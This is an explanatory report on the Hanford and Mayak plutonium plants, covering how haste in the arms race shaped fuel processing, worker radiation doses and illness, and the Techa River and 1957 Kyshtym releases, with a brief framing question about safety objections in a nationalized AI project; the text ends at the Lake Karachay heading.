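# Plutonium Plants Under Arms-Race Pressure: Worker Safety, Hidden Releases, and the Question of a Nationalized AI Project

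## What were the plutonium plants, and why were they built in such haste?

Plutonium is a heavy metal that hardly occurs in nature. One form, plutonium-239, can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and a piece the size of a softball is enough for a bomb. A state that wants plutonium has to make it in nuclear reactors, then extract it in chemical plants that dissolve the used fuel. The United States built the first such complex at Hanford, in Washington State, and started it up in 1944. The Soviet Union followed in 1948 with Mayak, in the southern Urals. Both plants operated in secret for about four decades and harmed workers and neighbors, who were told little about it.

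People disagree about how far the race between the two countries explains that record. A similar question now arises for artificial intelligence: if a government ran an AI project to compete with a rival, would its managers listen to safety objections from their own staff?

### From uranium to plutonium

Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei and keep the reaction going. Uranium-238 nuclei absorb others and turn into plutonium-239 within days, through two radioactive decays. The fragments of the split nuclei, called fission products, stay in the metal and cause most of the danger in the early steps.

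At Hanford, workers sealed uranium into aluminum cans to make "slugs" about 23 centimeters long and pushed them into tubes that ran through a huge block of graphite. The graphite slowed the neutrons so that uranium captured them more easily. According to *A Short History of Hanford Waste Generation, Storage, and Release* (Gephart, 2003), water from the Columbia River cooled the first eight reactors by passing once through the core, then stood for a while in a basin and flowed back to the river. In the core, minerals in the water captured neutrons and became radioactive. If a can split, fission products could get into the water too. The crew depended on heavy shielding to stop gamma rays and neutrons.

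Fuel fresh from a reactor is hot and intensely radioactive, so operators leave it in a pool to cool. This cooling time matters most for iodine-131, which has a half-life of 8.04 days, according to the National Academies. After 60 days, one part in 176 of it remains, compared with one part in 13 after 30 days and more than one part in six after 20 days. Cutting the wait from 60 days to 20 therefore makes the plutonium available 40 days sooner but sends about thirty times as much iodine-131 into the next step.

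According to Gephart, Hanford's planners first considered 60 to 65 days enough for irradiated fuel to cool, but the plant sometimes cut this to between 30 and 60 days when pressure for plutonium mounted. Indirect evidence suggests that some fuel cooled for less than three weeks in 1945. By about 1960 the average was 200 to 250 days.

Crews then took the slugs to concrete buildings up to 305 meters long, which they called canyons, and worked the equipment by remote control. They dissolved the cans and the uranium in hot sodium hydroxide and nitric acid. This released gases trapped in the solid metal, which went up a stack. Filters can catch much of the iodine, but Zhores Medvedev points out in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* that they can't catch krypton and xenon, because those gases are chemically inert. The National Academies rank fuel processing as a more important route of release than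 either the cooling water or the small airborne emissions at the reactors.

The plant then has to separate a small amount of plutonium from the uranium and fission products. Over its lifetime Hanford got about 67 metric tons of plutonium from 96,900 tons of uranium, or roughly 700 grams per ton. The wartime method used bismuth phosphate, a solid that carries plutonium out of solution when the plutonium is in one chemical state and leaves it behind when it is in another. Chemists removed fission products by switching the plutonium between the two states. They had to get the fission products below one part in ten million. Otherwise, the plutonium from each ton of uranium would have come with more than 100,000 curies of penetrating gamma radiation, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

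The bismuth phosphate process produced some 30 cubic meters of liquid waste for each ton of fuel. Workers pumped the most radioactive part into underground tanks and dumped the rest into the soil, according to the State of Oregon's *Hanford Tank Waste*. Newer plants used solvents instead of bismuth phosphate and eventually cut the volume to a few cubic meters per ton or less.

In the last step, workers turn purified plutonium into metal. Most of the intense gamma radiation is gone by then, and the main hazards are dust in the air and the risk of putting too much plutonium in one place.

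### Curies, grays and sieverts

One curie is 37 billion atomic decays a second. A household smoke detector contains about a millionth of a curie. Curies measure how much radioactivity a plant released, but not who received it. A million curies of xenon that blows away may do less harm than a few thousand curies of iodine that settles on pasture.

Two other units describe the dose a body receives. The gray measures the energy that radiation deposits in tissue, and the sievert adjusts this for biological effect. By convention, one gray counts as one sievert for gamma rays and as twenty for alpha particles, the heavy, short-range radiation that plutonium gives off. Older American documents use the rad, a hundredth of a gray, and the rem, a hundredth of a sievert. Soviet ones use the *ber*, which is the same as the rem. The still older roentgen corresponds to roughly a hundredth of a gray.

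A chest X-ray gives a dose of about 0.1 millisievert or less, an abdominal CT scan gives around 10, and natural background radiation gives most people 2 or 3 a year. American law allows radiation workers up to 50 a year. About 1,000 millisieverts received in a short time can cause radiation sickness, and 4,000 to 5,000 kills about half of those who get no treatment. The same total spread over years does less immediate harm, though it raises the risk of cancer. For comparison, *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010* puts the average external dose at Mayak in its first years at around 200 milligrays a year or higher.

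A worker standing beside a contaminated pipe receives an external dose, which a film badge can record and which stops when he walks away. Material that he breathes in or swallows keeps irradiating him from inside, and the badge does not record it. Where it goes in the body depends on its chemistry. Iodine, usually taken in through milk, collects in the thyroid gland, while strontium behaves like calcium and settles in bone. Plutonium's alpha particles cannot get through skin, so a sealed lump of it is fairly safe to hold, but plutonium inhaled as dust can stay in the lungs, liver and skeleton for decades.

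### The race

The American program began out of fear of a German bomb. The US Army ran it as the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves, and hired the chemical company DuPont to build and operate the plutonium plant. According to Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account of 1945, the engineers had to design the reactors from experience with a pile that ran at 0.2 kilowatt, and the separation plant from experiments on half a milligram of plutonium. Hanford's first reactor had an initial power of 250 megawatts, more than a million times that of the pile. A chemical company would normally have built a pilot plant first, but the project largely skipped that stage, and Groves later wrote that the great risk "simply had to be accepted."

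He and his staff did take one large precaution by choosing a remote site, a choice Gephart traces partly to worry about a major accident. In March 1943 the government took 640 square miles of sparsely settled land, including the towns of Hanford, White Bluffs and Richland, and gave residents about three weeks to leave. It brought in nearly 50,000 construction workers. The first reactor started in September 1944, less than two years after physicists in Chicago had shown that a controlled chain reaction was possible.

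That was still too slow for the schedule. In History News Network's *Kate Brown*, an interview about her book *Plutopia*, the historian Kate Brown says DuPont had promised to finish the plant by December 1944 but fell behind because laborers kept leaving the miserable construction camp. Groves wanted a bomb before the war ended. Army officials told the company to make up time, and Brown says its managers shortened the cooling of fuel against their better judgment. She puts the proper wait at about three months, longer than Gephart's figure. By then the German threat had faded. Medvedev says news that the German project had almost halted came at the end of 1943, but the work went on. Hanford's plutonium went into the test explosion in New Mexico in July 1945 and into the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki on August 9.

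General Electric replaced DuPont as the operator in 1946. The following year the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a new civilian agency, took over from the Army, but secrecy about the plant's operations and waste lasted for years afterwards (Gephart, 2010, *A Short History of Waste Management at the Hanford Site*). The AEC was responsible both for producing weapons material and for policing safety at its own production sites. A 1974 law split up the agency, and the weapons plants have belonged to the Department of Energy since 1977.

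The Soviet Union had run a small atomic project since 1943 and greatly expanded it within two weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima. In mid-August 1945 Stalin summoned his munitions chief and the physicist Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, and told them, "Provide us with atomic weapons in the shortest possible time!" According to *Making the Russian Bomb* (Cochran, Norris and Bukharin, 1995), a Special Committee took control on August 20, chaired by Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police and the labor camps. Nine days later the government created the First Chief Directorate to manage the new industry under him. After a meeting in January, Kurchatov (1946) noted that Stalin wanted the work done on "a Russian scale," without concern for cost.

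Beria could draw on the prison camps for labor. Medvedev counts 10,000 prisoners sent to the Mayak site in July 1946 and 20,376 there by the end of 1947. In 1948 prisoners and military builders together numbered 45,000. Many of the military builders had been prisoners of war in Germany, which made them suspect at home, and they lived much as the convicts did. Cochran and colleagues repeat a figure of 70,000 inmates from an undated CIA summary. Medvedev's numbers look more reliable because they are tied to specific months and years.

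Managers told to build the plant in the shortest possible time had no date they could safely meet. Beria visited the site on July 8, 1947, and put a new general in charge of construction. Two days later the plant's director lost his post. His successor lasted until November 29, so three men held the job within one year. When the first reactor was ready, the staff loaded it with about 150 tons of uranium, all that the country had at the time, so there was no second load if something went wrong.

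The reactor reached full power on June 22, 1948. The chemical plant produced its first plutonium concentrate in February 1949, and a third plant had converted it into metal by August, according to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*. On August 29, the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb. American experts had not expected one for nearly three more years, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

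Both countries then built more reactors. Mayak started the last of its five graphite reactors in September 1952, and the Soviet Union built two more plutonium complexes in Siberia. Hanford went from three wartime reactors to nine by 1963, the largest of which eventually ran at 4,400 megawatts, and the AEC added five at Savannah River in South Carolina. Together the fourteen American reactors made about 103.5 metric tons of plutonium, 65% of it at Hanford. The Wilson Center's *Plutopia*, a summary of a talk by Brown, reports her view that whenever one country's plant was in danger of a budget cut, an advance at the other country's plant would revive it. This pattern probably doesn't fit every budget cycle, but it does capture why the haste outlasted the war.

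### Richland and Ozersk

Each plant had its own town for permanent staff. At Hanford, the town was Richland. The Army wanted cheap barracks and apartments there, but DuPont insisted on family houses with lawns so that its good men would come, and it largely got its way. Brown told the Carnegie Council in an interview that the federal government owned Richland and the contractor ran it, with no elections and no private property. DuPont and later General Electric chose the shops and set prices. Only plant employees with a security clearance could settle there with their families, and no Black Americans lived there until 1951.

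Ozersk, the town beside Mayak, had fences, guards and passes, an idea Soviet planners took from the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. It was left off public maps and went by postal code names such as Chelyabinsk-40. In return, its residents earned about 30% more than comparable workers nearby and had well-stocked shops and excellent schools. They came to value the arrangement, and after the Soviet Union collapsed they voted to keep the fence.

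The plant towns were very good places to live for families who had known the Depression or the war, but a worker who lost his job also lost his family's house and their place in the town's school. Temporary laborers, who did much of the dirtiest work at both plants, lived outside the towns.

### What people knew about radiation by 1945

The best-known warning came from the radium dial painters. In the 1910s and 1920s, young women in American factories painted watch dials with luminous radium paint and used their lips to bring their brushes to a point. Many swallowed enough radium to destroy their jawbones, and some died of anemia or bone cancer. Their cases were direct evidence that a tiny quantity of radioactive material lodged in human bone could kill years later. In 1941 an American advisory committee used this evidence to set a limit of a tenth of a microgram of radium in the body.

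The Manhattan Project limited external radiation to 0.1 roentgen a day, the "tolerance dose" used in the United States since 1934. Over a working year of 300 days, that comes to about 300 millisieverts, six times the current American legal limit for workers. Plutonium was so new that nobody knew how it affected people, so the project's doctors reasoned from radium. They first allowed five micrograms in the body, then cut the limit to one in 1945 after animal experiments.

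The tolerance dose rested on the assumption that the body can repair any damage from radiation below some threshold. Geneticists already had reason to doubt this, because Hermann Muller had shown in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies. Brown says that research in the 1930s showed quite clearly that even low doses cause cancer and genetic damage, but that these findings competed with more hopeful views, including a belief that a little radiation is good for people. Medvedev, writing about Mayak, maintains that almost nothing was known at the time about radiation's genetic and carcinogenic effects, which is too strong given Muller's work and the dial painters. It is fairer to say that the danger of high doses and of swallowed radium was settled, but nobody could have said how many cancers to expect from moderate doses spread over years.

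Regulators later resolved the doubt on the side of caution by assuming that risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold. They therefore required operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" as well as under the legal maximum (Pappas 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was proposing to drop the first requirement for civilian plants while leaving the maximum doses unchanged, and the Energy Department had already stopped using it (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*).

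The managers believed the work was dangerous. DuPont's internal records called plutonium "super-poisonous," Brown told the Carnegie Council, and Soviet officials spoke of the plant as a battlefront where some people would die. The Soviet Union also had written rules early. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments* dates its general sanitary standards to 1948, the year the first reactor started. Medvedev dates the regulations on working conditions at Mayak to 1949, after several workers had received lethal doses.

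## What did the early years at Mayak do to its workers?

Doctors at Mayak diagnosed radiation sickness in more than 2,000 of the plant's early workers, and plutonium dust gave others cancer decades later. Most of the damage dates from the plant's first six or seven years.

### The reactor failure of 1949

The reactor was a stack of graphite with 1,124 aluminum tubes running through it, each about ten meters long. The tubes held some 40,000 uranium blocks in thin aluminum casings, and cooling water flowed around the blocks. Nobody had tested how well aluminum would withstand months of intense radiation while touching both water and hot graphite. It corroded, Medvedev writes, and water leaked into the graphite, which slows neutrons properly only when dry. After about five months of operation, tubes were failing throughout the reactor. The staff shut it down on January 20, 1949, and informed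 Stalin.

The fairly safe option was to let the blocks drop from the bottom of the tubes into a pool, as the designers had intended, and send them to the chemical plant later. But this would break some of the casings, and a block with a broken casing could not go back into a reactor. Nobody could calculate whether the fuel already held enough plutonium for a bomb. If it did not, the project would need a second load of uranium, which it did not have. Medvedev's production figures imply that the Central Asian mines yielded perhaps 50 tons of uranium metal in 1948. At that rate, those mines alone would have needed about three years to replace the 150 tons in the reactor, although Germany and Czechoslovakia supplied even more uranium at the time.

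The alternative was to pull the blocks out through the top of the reactor, into the hall where people worked, and sort them by hand so that the sound ones could go back in. Meanwhile, an aircraft factory would make new tubes with an anti-corrosion coating. A. K. Kruglov, who worked at the plant, wrote that removing the blocks would unavoidably irradiate the workers who did it. An account that Medvedev quotes describes the choice as "whether to save the people, or to save the uranium load." Beria, Kurchatov and two senior officials chose to save the uranium.

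The work took 39 days, in six-hour shifts around the clock. Crews removed 39,000 blocks, and someone had to look at each one. The blocks were hotter than boiling water and gave off intense gamma radiation. Efim Slavsky, then the reactor's chief engineer and later head of the Soviet atomic industry, recalled that all the male staff took part, along with "thousands of prisoners." Kurchatov went into the hall himself, since only he had experience in telling good fuel from bad. Slavsky believed Kurchatov would have died if he had stayed until the sorting was finished.

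Nobody knows how many people the repair killed. No dose readings from the hall are available, and Medvedev suspects that most of the instruments did not work. The clearest case is Boris Nikitin, the head of the chemical plant, who helped to identify defective blocks, developed radiation sickness and died in 1952 at 46. Medvedev also blames radiation for the early deaths of Kurchatov, at 57, and of Avraamy Zavenyagin, one of the officials behind the decision, at 55. That is possible, but there are many other causes of death at that age, and he has no full record of their doses. He is sure that the repair had more victims than the fight to contain the Chernobyl disaster, but this cannot be checked because nobody has published a list of the prisoners who did most of the sorting.

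### Inside the chemical plants

The separation plant, which dissolved the fuel, exposed its staff to high doses for years rather than weeks. Many of its operators were young women. The war had left the country short of men, so women were more likely to work at Mayak in the late 1940s and early 1950s than later, according to *Rate of Rare Liver Cancer High Among Russian Nuclear Workers, Particularly Women* (Georgetown University's Lombardi Comprehensive Cancer Center, 2025). *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system* (Azizova, Grigoryeva and Hamada, 2026) reports that more than a third of the men and women hired at Mayak's main plants between 1948 and 1982 were 20 or younger when they started.

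Medvedev says that doses were hardly measured in the first months. When film badges came into use, staff developed them only at the end of the day or even the week, too late to warn anyone. The badges also did not detect plutonium in the lungs. Medvedev dates the first dust masks to 1952, but *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010* describes 1949 to 1958 as a period without individual breathing protection. Perhaps masks arrived in 1952 but did not reach everyone.

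Conditions were also bad where workers turned plutonium into metal. "In some cases they were handling plutonium with their bare hands," said Christopher Loffredo, a scientist on the Georgetown study. The dust they breathed in while doing this was more dangerous than the skin contact.

Radiation also injured people working outdoors. In 1951 Angelina Guskova, one of the plant's first doctors, and her colleague G. D. Baisogolov treated 13 prisoners who had dug a trench beside the separation plant. Most of the radiation came from contaminated soil. Three of the prisoners had acute radiation sickness, which follows a large dose in a short time, and one of these three had received a fatal dose. Prisoners had no dosimeters, and no rule limited their total dose.

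### Yearly doses

The Soviet rules of 1948 allowed about 0.1 roentgen per shift, or 300 millisieverts over a working year, similar to the American tolerance dose at the time. Today's American limit is 50 millisieverts a year. *Mayak Health Report* (Standring, Dowdall and Mehli, 2008), a study for Norway's radiation authority, gives average doses by plant that were far above all these limits. Newer figures from Azizova and colleagues, which cover all the main plants together, are lower.

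| Workers and period | Average external dose per year (millisieverts) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor, 1949 | 936 | Standring and colleagues |
| Separation plant, 1949–1953 | more than 700 | Standring and colleagues |
| Separation plant, 1951 | about 1,130 | Medvedev |
| All main plants, 1951 | 250 | Azizova and colleagues |
| All main plants, about 1960 | 50 | Azizova and colleagues |
| All main plants, by 1980 | 8 | Azizova and colleagues |

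The average reactor worker in 1949 received a radiation dose three times the limit at the time and nearly nineteen times today's limit. In 1950 and again in 1951, more than 30% of workers received over 1,000 millisieverts.

These older averages are hard to reconcile with the newer ones. The newer figures cover everyone hired at the main plants, including people in less dangerous jobs. They are also estimates of the dose to the liver, which other tissue partly shields, though shielding explains little of the difference. *Risk of malignant skin neoplasms in a cohort of workers* uses the dose at the badge and still gives an average of only 300 millisieverts for 1951. The newer figures come from a long effort to rebuild each worker's record and are probably the better guide to the typical worker's dose. Even these figures put the 1951 average at about five times today's limit.

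Some workers received doses well above the average, accumulating 4 to 10 grays in their first three to five years, according to *Chronic Radiation Disease*, a report by Okladnikova, Pesternikova and other doctors in Ozersk. A dose that large is often fatal if received all at once. These workers received it over years, and most survived, but many became ill.

### Chronic radiation sickness

Guskova and Baisogolov described this illness in the early 1950s and named it chronic radiation sickness. Bone marrow, which makes blood cells, is among the tissues that radiation damages most easily. If exposure continues, the marrow cannot replace lost cells fast enough. In Mayak patients, the white blood cell count fell to between 30% and 65% of its starting level, and platelets, which help blood to clot, fell to between 50% and 60%. Red cell counts usually held steady. Many patients also had exhaustion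 and low, unstable blood pressure, and about a quarter showed signs of physical damage to the nervous system. Three workers whose doses had exceeded 4 grays in a year and 7 in total died of bone marrow failure.

Doctors found most cases through routine checks. They examined every worker before the job began and then monthly, quarterly or yearly, with blood counts and visits to a neurologist. Workers with suspicious results went to a specialized hospital. Workers who were diagnosed moved to jobs without radiation, although doctors could not always insist on this in a plant under pressure to produce.

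Fatigue and low blood pressure are common complaints, so the blood counts are the main evidence. Okladnikova and colleagues report white cell counts below 4.9 billion per liter in 95% of patients while the disease was developing, but many healthy people have counts like that. At a stricter and more informative cutoff of 4.0 billion, 43.5% of patients had low counts, compared with 0.8% at their first examination. Most counts recovered once the exposure stopped, and decades later only about 5% were still that low.

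The number of chronic radiation sickness diagnoses is fairly well established. *Registry for Chronic Radiation Sickness in a Cohort of Mayak PA Workers* (Azizova and Bannikova, 2020) lists 2,068 cases, 1,517 in men and 551 in women. Medvedev repeats an older official figure of 2,089 for radiation sickness of any kind. By the time of diagnosis, the patients in the registry had received an average of about 1 gray to the bone marrow from external gamma rays. The illness became more common as that dose rose, as one would expect if radiation caused it. It was not associated with the dose from plutonium, which mostly settles outside the bone marrow.

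Of the patients with chronic radiation sickness, 97.9% had started work between 1948 and 1954. *Mortality among workers with chronic radiation sickness* found that between 6% and 28% of the people hired from 1948 to 1958 developed the disease, depending on the plant. It found no cases among people hired later, when annual doses had fallen steeply.

Okladnikova and colleagues also looked at 563 deaths among these patients. Cancer accounted for 44.7% and cardiovascular disease for 43%, but those are the leading causes of death among older people generally, so the shares prove little. Leukemia was the main cause of death among patients in the plant's first three to seven years, which is more striking because leukemia is normally rare and is one of the first cancers to appear after heavy exposure.

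### The Mayak Worker Cohort

To find out how many later deaths radiation caused, researchers need to compare workers who received high doses with similar workers who received low ones. Russian scientists set up the Mayak Worker Cohort for this purpose in the 1980s. Its broad form covers 25,757 people who started work at the main plants or at the two supporting plants for water treatment and mechanical repair between 1948 and 1982. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models* notes that the workers' average external dose was larger than that of the Japanese atomic bomb survivors and far larger than that of Hanford's workers.

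Many recent papers cover only the 22,377 workers from the main plants, a quarter of them women. By the end of 2018, 14,362 had died, and researchers knew the cause of almost all these deaths. Follow-up is weaker for the 41% who moved away from Ozersk. A Russian privacy law prevented researchers from collecting information on them after 2005.

Estimates of external dose come mainly from film badges. Badge readings exist for more than 80% of the years worked, according to *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses*, but about a fifth of the workers have none. For missing years, researchers estimate the dose from the person's job history.

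Plutonium doses are much harder to estimate. About 17,000 workers could have inhaled plutonium, but only about 8,000 gave the urine samples needed to estimate how much. This monitoring began only in the 1960s, according to *Incidence risk of hepatobiliary malignant neoplasms in the cohort of workers* (Zhuntova, Bannikova and Azizova, 2024), so a worker who inhaled plutonium in 1950 might have given a first sample more than ten years later. Researchers measure the plutonium still being excreted and estimate the dose using a model of how plutonium moves between the lungs, blood, liver and bones. Small errors in the model can cause large errors in the estimated doses, and they bias the estimates for many workers in the same direction.

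### Cancer

Lung cancer is the largest effect. *Lung Cancer in the Mayak Workers Cohort* (Stram, Sokolnikov and Napier, 2021) analyzed 930 deaths from it and reported the excess relative risk, which is the proportional rise in the death rate for each gray of dose. For external gamma rays, this was 0.19 per gray, or 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.31. For plutonium, it was 3.5 per gray for men and 8.9 for women at age 60. The men's figure is about 18 times the one for gamma rays, close to the factor of 20 that radiation protection rules assign to alpha particles. The women's figure is higher partly because it measures the rise relative to their starting rate of lung cancer, which is lower because women smoked less.

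An example shows what such a number means. The basic model is:

death rate = baseline rate × (1 + excess relative risk per gray × dose)

If 50 out of 1,000 men would die of lung cancer without any radiation, a plutonium dose of 0.2 gray to each man's lungs would be expected to add 50 × 3.5 × 0.2 = 35 deaths, for a total of 85. A gamma dose of 1 gray, five times as large, would add only 50 × 0.19 × 1 = 9.5 deaths. The baseline of 50 is a round number, and the calculation applies the risk at age 60 to every age.

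When Stram and colleagues allowed for errors in the plutonium doses, the interval for men widened from 2.3–4.6 to 1.5–8.9. The 35 extra deaths in the example could then be anywhere from 15 to 89. Even the low end is well above zero, so the uncertainty is about how much lung cancer plutonium caused, not whether it caused any.

Researchers can partly account for smoking by comparing smokers with smokers, since most of the workers' files record whether they smoked. But *Beyond Two-Stage Models for Lung Carcinogenesis in the Mayak Workers* divides people only into those who had smoked and those who never had, so it doesn't distinguish light smokers from heavy ones. Smoking would still distort the result if the workers with the most plutonium also smoked the most.

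Liver cancer affected far fewer people, but its link to plutonium is strong. Zhuntova and colleagues found 62 cases and an excess relative risk of 7.56 per gray of alpha dose to the liver (interval 3.44 to 17.63). They found no clear effect of external gamma rays after accounting for plutonium. Sixteen of the 62 cases were angiosarcomas, tumors of the blood vessels that rarely occur in the liver. Eleven of these sixteen patients were women, and eleven had worked in plutonium production. Researchers could estimate the plutonium dose for fifteen of the sixteen, and eleven of those had received between 6 and 21 grays to the liver, many times the average of 0.25.

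A release from Georgetown University's Lombardi Comprehensive Cancer Center reports 13 angiosarcomas in a similar group of workers and puts the normal rate at about one in 100 million people. The center's researchers first suspected that women were biologically more vulnerable, but now think the more likely reason is that women did the dirtiest jobs in the earliest years. The doses fit this explanation, since among workers with plutonium measurements, women's average liver dose was more than twice that of men.

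Bone cancer also becomes more common as the plutonium dose rises, according to *The effects of chronic diseases on plutonium urinary excretion in former workers*. But the disease is so rare that any estimate of the size of the risk rests on few cases.

### Heart disease and stroke

Circulatory disease killed more of the workers than anything else, but the evidence linking it to radiation is much less clear. Azizova and colleagues studied 6,019 such deaths and found an excess relative risk of 0.03 per gray of gamma radiation, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.08, which is compatible with no effect. They then separated the dose each worker received in high-exposure years from the dose received in low-exposure years. For the dose received in years above 25 to 50 milligrays, the risk rose by about 5% per gray, which was barely statistically significant.

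In the same analysis, doses received slowly appeared to protect people by an implausible amount. More likely, workers with long careers in safer jobs were healthier to begin with, or differed in some other way that the model did not account for. Such differences could also explain part of the small increase at high dose rates.

Studies of diagnoses find more effects of radiation than studies of deaths. An earlier analysis of the cohort, summarized in *Ionizing radiation, cerebrovascular disease, and consequent dementia*, put the excess relative risk of developing disease in the brain's blood vessels at 0.46 per gray, but found no significant rise in deaths from it. Radiation may cause mostly milder disease, or doctors may have examined the most exposed workers more closely and so diagnosed more cases.

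### The people outside the count

The cohort includes only people hired by the main plants and two supporting ones, so it leaves out prisoners and construction-battalion soldiers, including those who sorted fuel in 1949, and the outside crews who cleaned up after later accidents. Medvedev found no statistics on radiation injuries among the prisoners or soldiers. The secret police sent many of them to remote mines in the Far East after their work at Mayak ended to keep them from talking, so doctors in Ozersk could not have followed their health.

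Recent analyses also exclude 43 staff members who developed acute radiation sickness after sudden bursts of gamma rays and neutrons, including those hurt in criticality accidents. This is reasonable in a study of slow exposure, but it means the published risk figures do not account for all the harm, even among permanent employees.

New results may become scarcer. The US Department of Energy began helping to fund the research in 1994 but ended its support after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025, *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals*). American and Russian scientists have since been finishing five joint projects, including one on cancer deaths among Mayak workers, but many of their findings had not been published by the end of 2025.

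## What did Mayak release, and what were the villagers told?

Three main releases from Mayak contaminated the surrounding countryside. The plant discharged liquid waste into the Techa River from 1949 to 1956, one of its waste tanks exploded in 1957, and in 1967 wind blew radioactive dust off a lake the plant used as a dump. Soviet authorities moved about 18,000 villagers out of the worst areas and kept the reason secret until 1989.

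### The Techa River

The Techa is a small river that begins near the plant and runs 240 kilometers through farming country. About 28,000 people lived in the villages on its banks. They drank from the river, fished and bathed in it, and watered their cattle and vegetable gardens with it. The smaller villages had no wells, and people who had wells often preferred the taste of the river water, according to *Analysis of Chronic Radiation Sickness Cases in the Population* (Kossenko, Akleyev and colleagues, 1994), a report by doctors and scientists at the Urals clinic that follows these villagers.

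Mayak released waste into the Techa, a river that people drank from, because plutonium output was growing rapidly and the plant had no reliable technology for handling the waste, according to *Review of historical monitoring data on Techa River contamination* (Vorobiova, Degteva and colleagues, 1999). The plant kept its most concentrated waste in tanks and sent weaker solutions, below a thousandth of a curie per liter, to the river. A liter at that limit still held as much radioactivity as a thousand smoke detectors.

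Glen Reeves, the American physician who wrote the foreword to the clinic's report, says that Soviet scientists at the time thought the discharges posed no threat to people downstream. He blames this partly on Trofim Lysenko, a biologist Stalin favored, who did not believe that low exposures cause illness later. The scientists may really have thought the discharges were harmless, but no one measured radiation in the river or the villages until the summer of 1951, and the discharges had begun in the fall of 1949.

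By then a big spring flood had spread the contamination over meadows and kitchen gardens, so people were taking it in through milk and vegetables as well as water. Metlino, a village of 1,200 people seven kilometers downstream of the outlet, was the worst placed. The first survey recorded 5 roentgens an hour on parts of the shore of its pond, enough to give anyone standing there today's American yearly limit for radiation workers in about an hour.

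*Environmental dose reconstruction for the Urals population* puts the total discharge at 2.75 million curies, the usual figure. About 95% of this entered the river between March 1950 and November 1951, at an average of 4,300 curies a day. Nearly a quarter was strontium-90 and cesium-137, which take about 30 years to lose half their radioactivity.

Critics later alleged that the plant had released far more short-lived material than these figures allowed for. In response, Degteva, Shagina and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the discharges of 1949 to 1951 again in *Reevaluation of Waterborne Releases of Radioactive Materials from the Mayak Production Association*. Their total of 3.1 million curies is only about 12% higher than the old one. The bigger change is that they attribute about half of it to accidents in late 1951. If they are right, roughly half of the radioactivity reached the river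 after the first survey had found dangerous levels at Metlino.

The plant cut its discharges to 9,500 curies in 1952 and to no more than 2,000 a year after that. Protecting the villagers took longer. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* dates the first restrictions on the upper river to 1951, but the general ban on drinking, fishing and bathing came only in 1953. Every village had wells by the end of 1954.

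The authorities gave no explanation for the ban, so many people kept using the river. In 1956 the state created a "river militia" to keep them away. It also fenced off the contaminated meadows with barbed wire and dammed the upper river to hold back the worst of the sediment.

The evacuation of Metlino lasted from 1953 to 1956. Between 1956 and 1960 the authorities moved about 6,300 people from other villages, again without telling them why. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments* says the moves had limited effect because people had already received most of their dose.

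Some villages stayed, including Muslyumovo, 78 kilometers below the outlet, which still had 2,550 residents in 1995. Kurmanovo, a smaller village ten kilometers farther downstream, no longer exists, even though its people had received lower average doses than Muslyumovo's. In the summer of 2004, strontium-90 in the water at Muslyumovo averaged six times the level at which Russian rules call for action. Bans on drinking, fishing, bathing and grazing were still in force a few years later but were not strictly enforced, and some local people probably still used the river.

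### The explosion of 1957

The concentrated waste that the plant kept out of the river caused the second release, known as the Kyshtym accident after the nearest town on public maps. The waste sat in metal tanks inside concrete vaults, with 70 to 80 tons in each tank. Fission products give off heat as they decay, so the tanks needed a constant flow of cooling water.

In September 1957 the temperature control on tank 14 failed, and too little cooling water reached the tank. The waste heated up until all its liquid had evaporated, leaving dry salts at 330 to 350 degrees Celsius. Mayak's separation process left both sodium nitrate and sodium acetate in the waste. Nitrates supply oxygen, as they do in gunpowder, and acetate burns. At 4:20 p.m. on September 29 the tank blew up in a chemical explosion, with no nuclear chain reaction.

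The tank had held about 20 million curies. About 90% of that fell within five kilometers, and the remaining 2 million curies drifted north-northeast in a cloud. Over the next ten or eleven hours, fallout from the cloud formed a strip about 300 kilometers long and 30 to 50 wide, now called the East Urals Radioactive Trace. About 270,000 people lived there, in 217 settlements. That number exaggerates the danger, because the strip's outer edge is where strontium reached twice the level that nuclear tests had left everywhere. Officials later judged about 1,000 square kilometers unsafe to live in.

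This time the response began quickly. Specialists from the plant measured radiation along the strip that same night, and officials approved an emergency program on October 2. They moved the three nearest villages, Berdyanish, Satlykovo and Galikaeva, within two weeks. The residents had to wash and change all their clothes. Crews destroyed their houses and slaughtered and buried their animals. Other villages waited much longer:

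| Time after the explosion | Villages moved | People |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 14 days | 3 | about 1,100 |
| About 250 days | 7 | 2,280 |
| 330 to 670 days | 12 | 8,300 |

These figures add up to nearly 11,700 people, while *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments* counts about 10,200.

People who stayed through the first winter ate food from contaminated land. Part of the harvest was in the open when the cloud passed, so fallout had settled directly on the grain. Officials set no limits for radioactivity in food until May 1958, and the only laboratory in the region that could measure it was at Mayak. Over two years, inspectors withdrew food and fodder equal to 2% or 3% of one year's total.

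In early 1958 the authorities closed 700 square kilometers to residents and farming, and police guarded it. Villagers kept using parts of the land because they had too little clean pasture and hay elsewhere, and because the authorities had not told them it was radioactive.

The people of the three nearest villages received the highest doses, an average of 570 millisieverts to the bone marrow. Doctors who examined them found lowered blood counts but no acute radiation sickness. The counts had returned to normal one to two years later. These examinations do not support some popular accounts of 200 or more deaths from radiation sickness, at least among the villagers.

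The people who remained on the strip received a total dose of 4,500 person-sieverts, compared with about 1,300 for the evacuated villagers. But the average for each person who remained was about 17 millisieverts, less than the dose from two abdominal CT scans.

### Lake Karachay

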